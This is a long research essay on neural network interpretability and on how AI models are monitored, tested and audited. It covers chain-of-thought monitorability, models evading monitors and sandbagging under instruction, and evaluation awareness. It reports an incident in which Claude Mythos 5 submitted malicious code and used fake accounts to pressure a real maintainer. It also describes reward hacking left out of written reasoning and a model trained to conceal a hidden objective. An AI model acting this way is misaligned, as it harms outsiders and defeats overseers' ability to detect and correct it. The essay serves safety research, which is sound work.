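The leading explanation for unreadable neurons was superposition, in which features overlap to save room. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three. The simplest needs only two neurons and two features. Suppose feature A has the direction (0.7, 0.7) and feature B has (0.7, −0.7). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and the network has room for both. But the first neuron responds to both features, so anyone who studied it alone would find it confusing.

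Elhage and colleagues showed that tiny networks use superposition in some conditions, but Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large language models. They also point out that sparse autoencoders can find readable features even without superposition, so the success of autoencoders doesn't prove that large models use it.

### What sparse autoencoders found and what they lost

Sparse autoencoders did find features that studying individual neurons had missed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and others had studied neuron by neuron. The earlier work had found neurons that detected curves, but the set had gaps. The autoencoders found curve detectors that filled those gaps, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

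To measure what an autoencoder loses, researchers replace a model's activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He took the damaged model's loss and used scaling curves, which show how loss falls as training uses more computing power, to find how much computing power would normally produce that loss. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. He couldn't convert most papers' figures this way, so the range is rough. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could do more damage.

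Papers often reported a figure called "loss recovered", which sounded much better. One participant in the discussion gave an example in which the original model has a loss of 2, the autoencoder raises it to 3, and wiping out the activations altogether raises it to 13:

loss recovered = (13 − 3) ÷ (13 − 2) ≈ 91 per cent

The figure is high because almost anything is better than wiping out the activations. A language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda accepted Bushnaq's main point. Nanda guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway and wanted to judge them by how well they performed on practical tasks, as his team later did.

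Bushnaq also noted that researchers can easily get perfect reconstruction by using the neurons themselves as the features. In 2024 that looked like a trivial way to get a perfect score, but it becomes an attractive option if neurons turn out to be readable, since it loses no information.

### A dead salmon and some cleaner neurons

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches, found areas of the brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers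 to test each explanation against a specific alternative and state how uncertain it is. A report that most neurons have a sensible description is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many would seem to have one in an untrained network.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. The finding removed one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, though it didn't show that each neuron has a clear meaning.

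In April 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back* compared two designs of language model. A dense model uses all its neurons on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few experts. The researchers trained probes to detect a concept from one neuron or from several. In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough to detect the concept. Single neurons did much worse in dense models, which suggests that those models spread a concept over more neurons.

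### Cammarata's case against superposition

Cammarata went back to the examples that had persuaded the field, some of which he had helped to find. The most famous was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In 2019 he and Olah had also seen a car feature spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second example.

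Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron. He found instead that the smaller networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular cars.

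This is the strongest part of his case, because the two explanations predict different results and he tested them by changing the size. But the missing curve detectors were in InceptionV1's early layers, whereas he aimed his repair at the late ones. And a result for an image classifier may not hold for language models.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' argument that training favours neurons with more than one meaning, because their calculation shows why a neuron would respond to two situations but not whether those situations would be related.

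Someone who looks hard enough can find a link between almost any two things. A V shape is a plausible link between cats and cars, but Cammarata found it when he already knew which two things he had to connect. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers could watch a neuron early in training and predict its later offshoots.

For language models, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its neurons can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so he judges these two "poles" of each neuron separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He says that models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results, and that dense and mixture-of-experts models seem roughly alike.

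Cammarata advises against relying too heavily on his 90 per cent figure, which depends on how much of a neuron's activity he includes. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and Trump's associates. One for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these weaker responses as offshoots of the neuron's main function, but a stricter judge might count some as separate functions. He also found that an automated tool had attributed unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because the tool examined only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

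### Can a description predict what a neuron will do?

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire supplied a more formal test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They concluded that researchers can concentrate on strong activations, because the model's performance depends mostly on those.

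They describe the damage as modest, but Bushnaq's warning about loss applies here too. If halving the computing power used in training raised the loss by 3 per cent, for example, a rise of 2.9 per cent would be like losing almost half the computing power. That would still be much better than the autoencoders Bushnaq described. But a small average loss can hide large errors on rare inputs, which may matter most for safety.

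Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's function by its connections. They trace which earlier parts of the model activate the neuron and which later parts use its output, and group similar cases into "modes". Texts that look unrelated can count as one mode if they activate the neuron through the same connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

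AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted these estimates, they undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. This test covered only strong activations.
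- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result would be hard to explain if the descriptions were just plausible stories, because the neuron responded to new text as predicted. But the 95 per cent figure doesn't show that the descriptions are precise. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would still separate its passages from most random text. A passage about Utah would be a better test.

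Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time, both for passages where the neuron fires and for those where it doesn't. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it flags will be correct. That would be a serious limitation for a neuron that fired only when a model was planning to deceive someone.

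### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, used a different standard in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They asked what concept a neuron's contribution to the residual stream represents. The residual stream is the running total of activations that a language model passes from layer to layer. Each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers to it, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If the list is (1, −2), an activation of 3 adds (3, −6) and an activation of −1 adds (−1, 2). A neuron therefore always changes the total along the same line, even though it can fire for many reasons.

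One neuron in a Llama model fired both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output, which adds the concept "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

By this standard, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that works in many unrelated contexts can still pass if it adds the same thing in each. Cammarata's 90 per cent is a percentage of poles, not cases, and depends on whether a pole's various activations seem related. The two figures therefore can't confirm each other, although both suggest that earlier methods made neurons look less readable than they are.

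Shone and Dunlap also answered two older objections. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, although researchers had thought the meaning changed from layer to layer. Researchers had also found that facts were spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they try neurons as detectors and auditing tools.

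They read the outputs with the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed this technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In a forum comment, Viswanath quotes Anthropic's estimate that the lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, and reports experiments on a Llama model in which the activity it misses also affected the output. A neuron might therefore add a second concept that the lens can't show, in which case the figure of 1 per cent would be too low.

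### Who benefits from the good news?

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if customers and investors believe that networks are readable. It also supplied the 90 per cent estimate and the only detailed test of neuron descriptions. But it has not only defended its own methods. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* called sparse autoencoders the most successful tools of their kind yet, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder Eric Ho, credited his team with disentangling superposition. Cammarata, who used to be pessimistic about detailed understanding, now says superposition was mostly the wrong diagnosis. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that people can understand the models it sells, though Shone and Dunlap ran their main example on a model from Meta.

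### Objections to the neuron studies

An outside group that posts as inneratom-ai checked Goodfire's sparsity result on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models.

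Goodfire's figure also leaves out the model's "shared expert", which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched and kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the figure was about 18 per cent. For the same rise in loss, ranking all the neurons together brought it down to 12 per cent, which is still sparse.

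The router may also make expert neurons look simpler than they are. If it sends an expert only cooking recipes, one of that expert's neurons may seem specific to onions because it never receives other text that would activate it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It has invited Goodfire to respond and plans to test the 90 per cent claim next.

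testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objected that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used. Safety researchers worry most about surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post suggests testing on nonsense, on strange tokens that make models malfunction, on prompts written to defeat safeguards, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a good objection to relying on neuron descriptions for safety, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

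Even if neurons are readable, other parts of a model may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in neurons but something like it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater. Her main reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers who study the residual stream would still need tools to separate overlapping features.

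*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that well-known researchers were also unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Before the companion study appeared, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

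### Readable parts and an understood whole

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be about right, because someone can know what each part does without knowing what the parts do together. ARC's researchers could inspect every number in their 432-parameter network and still couldn't fully explain it. A model that uses 286,000 neurons on each token is far harder to explain, even if every neuron has a good label.

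Bushnaq describes another way in which good labels for the parts might not give a simple account of the whole model. Imagine a model that represents 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. A circuit that stores facts about elephants reads the "elephant" direction, while one that predicts allergies reads "furry". If researchers draw a diagram using animals, the allergy circuit has small connections to hundreds of them. If they use attributes, the elephant circuit connects to all 50. Both diagrams are accurate, but neither makes the whole model simple. One reader replied that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that some circuits would still be very hard to recognise in a diagram of attributes alone.

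A fair test of whether neurons are readable would fix the definition of "one job" in advance and draw neurons at random from several models, including dense ones. Judges would use a description of each neuron, without having seen how it was written, to predict the neuron's weak and strong activations on unusual text and on text that almost fits the description. The researchers would repeat this with an untrained network. If the descriptions predicted activations much better for the trained models, Cammarata would be right about neurons. If they predicted only strong activations on ordinary text, his claim would need to be much narrower.

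Testing whether anyone understands the whole network is harder. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with estimates based on its description. Researchers could do this for all of a model's neurons at once and express the damage as an equivalent loss of computing power, as Bushnaq did for autoencoders. Small errors that are harmless in one neuron might ruin the model when repeated across hundreds of thousands. If the model still performed well, that would show that the descriptions capture most of what the neurons do, though a person might still be unable to follow how the neurons interact. To test whether people can, researchers could have them use the descriptions to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar prompts, and compare their accuracy with that of people who have read only the prompts.

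## Do outputs and written reasoning reveal enough?

Nobody can yet explain a whole network by combining descriptions of its neurons. This would matter less if people could learn what they need from a model's outputs. Debate, behavioural evaluation and AI control all depend to some degree on people being able to do this. Researchers using these methods gained a new kind of evidence when developers began training models to write out long chains of thought before answering or acting.

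### Why written reasoning raised hopes

A language model passes its activations through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something. Suppose a model can perform ten steps per token, each depending on the one before. To solve a problem that needs 100 such steps, it has to write down intermediate results at least nine times and read them back. If it writes them in ordinary English, a person or another model can follow part of the work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation when tasks are hard enough.

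Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that a dangerous plan might well be difficult enough to require written reasoning, so developers could watch that reasoning for signs that a model intended to misbehave. The paper's co-authors included Hubinger, Irving, Nanda, Hendrycks, Shah and Shlegeris, who disagree about much else. This was unusually lucky for people who expected networks to stay opaque, because models were producing a partly readable record of their reasoning that nobody had to extract from their activations.

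The paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "new and fragile". Developers could lose it by changing how they reward models. Earlier in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. This is Yudkowsky's warning about detectors, applied to text. Developers could also lose the opportunity by changing how they design models. If the model in the example could send its activations through the same layers ten times before writing a token, it could finish all 100 steps without writing anything down. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

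### How often models state what influenced them

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that reasoning directly, so they usually check whether the chain of thought mentions an influence they know was present.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably influenced it and should appear in a faithful chain of thought. On average, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. They also trained models on tasks with a planted loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The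 models learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99 per cent of cases, but on most of these tasks it appeared in their chains of thought less than 2 per cent of the time.

These figures are evidence against treating written reasoning as a complete account of a model's reasons. They are weaker evidence against the argument from necessity, because a model can use a hint in a single step. A model that doesn't mention a professor's opinion might still be unable to work out a long plan without writing some of it down.

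Other tests have given mixed results. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, inserted a mistake or paraphrased it to see whether the answer depended on the text. It also describes a hint test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, though the test used only one type of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of ordinary questions that can't both have the same answer, without planted hints. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and justified it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were again more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

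For safety, monitorability may be a more useful standard than faithfulness. A monitor doesn't need every reason behind an action if the text contains enough to reveal the problem. Conversely, *Lie to Me* reports that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two easily computed measures that another language model can score: legibility, which is whether a person could follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Neither measure proves that the text is honest.

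*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what developers would have to show before basing a safety case on a model's written reasoning. They would need evidence that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. They would also need either evidence that the written reasoning stayed monitorable or a second model that could translate it into monitorable text.

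### Models that need to write less

Both requirements became harder to meet in 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so a monitor has less to read. OpenAI reported a broader decline in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card describes the decline as "substantial" and present at most output lengths.

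Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its own written reasoning when told to. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a test of this ability, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. This is a problem for monitoring, because written reasoning is good evidence only while the model can't easily shape it for a reader.

OpenAI then instructed Astra to avoid detection. The model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that these results came largely from tests with such instructions, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it is inclined to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid one line of reasoning inside text about something else, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument from necessity.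 But the range of such tasks grows as models learn to do more without writing, so a task that needed a long chain of thought last year may need a short one now.

Forkast attributes some of the change to "recurrent depth", a design in which a model reuses layers before producing a token. This resembles the latent reasoning that Korbak and colleagues had warned about. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz confirms that OpenAI used the design but thinks some people read too much into it. He is more alarmed by an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who still makes chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring the company's main bet but writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Pachocki co-wrote the hopeful paper of July 2025, and the warning about fragility came true at his own company about 14 months later.

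OpenAI still reads chains of thought. It monitors all of Astra's work with tools, which takes significant computing power, and can alert people who can stop a job. It also says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, which is a considerable concession from a company whose main safeguard is a black-box method.

### Tests that a model recognises

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers can still watch what a model does. But evaluation awareness makes test results less reliable, as the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested.

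A simple model shows how misleading the results can be. Suppose an AI system never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at some fixed rate. Then

observed rate = rate when unaware × share of tests it fails to recognise

If a system misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it fails to recognise a test, and never when it recognises one, then a system that recognises 20 per cent of tests will misbehave in 8 per cent of them. A successor that recognises 90 per cent will misbehave in only 1 per cent. The successor looks eight times as safe, even though both systems behave identically when they fail to recognise a test.

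A model may also act worse if it believes its surroundings are simulated, with no real people in them, than it would if it thought the consequences were real. Testers would then overestimate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered both problems after an incident in July 2026.

### What Mythos 5 stated and what it did

The institute had given AI agents "capture the flag" exercises, in which they try to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach the data through an open-source project on the real internet. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the exercise, to accept it. The attack failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment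 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", meaning invented characters, so it might have made an honest mistake about where the exercise ended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at the institute. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically condenses the record into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added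 up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Starting from each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The plain prohibition was far more effective at stopping the attack than evidence that the victim was real, though it was still not reliable.

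This result is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a model by interviewing it. Amodei worried that the model would lie in such interviews. Here, given enough information, Mythos 5 gave the right answer and attacked anyway, so it would have scored well on an ethics questionnaire despite failing a test of its conduct.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed this gap too, often continuing the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models. Timing may also explain part of the gap. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Its assessment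 may therefore have changed between its first answer and the later attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the full chains of thought, so the case also tests what written reasoning reveals. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model. Its most common one was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the maintainer could not be an outsider because a proper exercise would never require attacking one. Every invalid justification the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have permitted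 the model to go on.

They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, even when the models did so by reaching convenient false conclusions. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. But the researchers had no access to the details of training and describe their evidence for the cause as relatively indirect.

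In 2025, researchers hoped to monitor models by looking for an intention to misbehave in their written reasoning. A model that first persuades itself that nobody will be hurt may never write down such an intention, and for monitoring this matters more than why the model reasons that way. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, which found that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

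Even so, the institute calls the chains of thought crucial to understanding the incident at all. They helped investigators who already knew something had gone wrong more than they would have helped a monitor trying to detect it.

### The same behaviour in 100 scenarios

To see whether the attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models on them, 200 to 500 times each. In every exercise, the model had a permitted target and a summary of its earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it stopped before trying, the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

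| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
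| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last two rows show what written reasoning can reveal beyond behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to. It might do worse if the attack were easier or if it were more capable. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since it used up its context in 153 of 200 runs.

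The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its chains of thought. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better aims and how much from better recognition of tests, which is the ambiguity in the simple formula above. Mythos 5 may also have recognised some tests without writing it down. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time, though the question may have suggested the idea.

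Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89 per cent of runs it said that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for Sol. OpenAI's own evaluations found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but in the institute's test Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. It may have attacked because it thought there was nobody to harm, but the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. OpenAI acknowledges that finding no failures in its own tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

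Järviniemi and colleagues advise against ignoring misconduct by a model that says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking a real person. They also cite OpenAI's finding that, in 0.76 per cent of the company's real internal traffic, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation. Bad behaviour in a test should therefore be taken seriously even if the model says it believed the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model knew that someone was watching.

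### How people found the incidents

Testers can also learn from what models do outside tests or beyond their intended limits. The known incidents of 2026 came to light through black-box evidence. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to passages from the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the activity took place on 25–28 July, and there were 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises. The first clue was the sort of network traffic that security teams watch for with human intruders, and noticing it didn't require examining a model's activations or anything it had written.

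Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 past transcripts. The search missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic noticed in August only because it was gathering files to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. That batch contained the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

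Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as severe. This is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic hadn't missed another incident of the same kind in those records.

So behavioural evidence was enough to detect these incidents, but detection took up to three days in the institute's case and about seven months for the January incident. The attempts also left obvious traces, since a model that thinks it is taking part in an exercise has little reason to hide its actions. The known incidents are only those that somebody's methods could detect, so they show that black-box methods catch some serious misconduct but not what fraction they catch.

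### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR weighed this kind of evidence earlier in the year in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the released version of Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody knew then that an early version had already broken into an outside system during an evaluation in January. That happened in testing, not in ordinary use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote. But it shows that incidents can go undetected, so a lack of known incidents can be much weaker evidence of low risk than a lack of incidents would be.

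Anthropic made a broader argument in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The company claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given its alignment assessment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

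Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that, as of July, misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, as the company had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

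The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. A more thorough audit might find the safeguards better or worse. The argument that persuaded METR was mostly about inability. Clymer and colleagues had expected this kind of safety case to be the first to stop working as models improved.

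## Do internal methods find what behavioural tests miss?

As models write down less of their reasoning and recognise more tests, their behaviour becomes a poorer guide to their aims. White-box methods might make up for this. But a tool that reads activations adds little if an auditor could have learned the same thing by talking to the model or searching its training data. The most useful experiments therefore compare the tool with simpler methods on the same task, and there are still few of them. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

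### Searching for a planted aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams with different levels of access to find it. This "auditing game" has a known right answer, which audits of ordinary models lack. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which are models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor could notice the chocolate in recipes just by chatting with the model, but to find the objective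 they had to work out that this and dozens of other oddities were all attempts to exploit a reward model's errors.

Success in the original game depended heavily on access to the training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data without the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. In a real audit, such text might be very rare or absent.

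Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this help away. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder on generic text, and gave them to an agent that could also talk to the model. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

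This is good evidence that activations can reveal something that conversation alone rarely does. But the researchers had advantages that a real auditor would lack. They placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs at a later layer never mentioned reward models, though it often mentioned individual biases. The invented study also gave the planted aim a name, which a model's own bad aims might not have.

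The NLA also started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on what it had already learned about the Oxford study as well as on the activations it was reading. This makes the result weaker evidence that the tool reads activations accurately. The problem doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants the answer, because a company can build an NLA from any model it owns.

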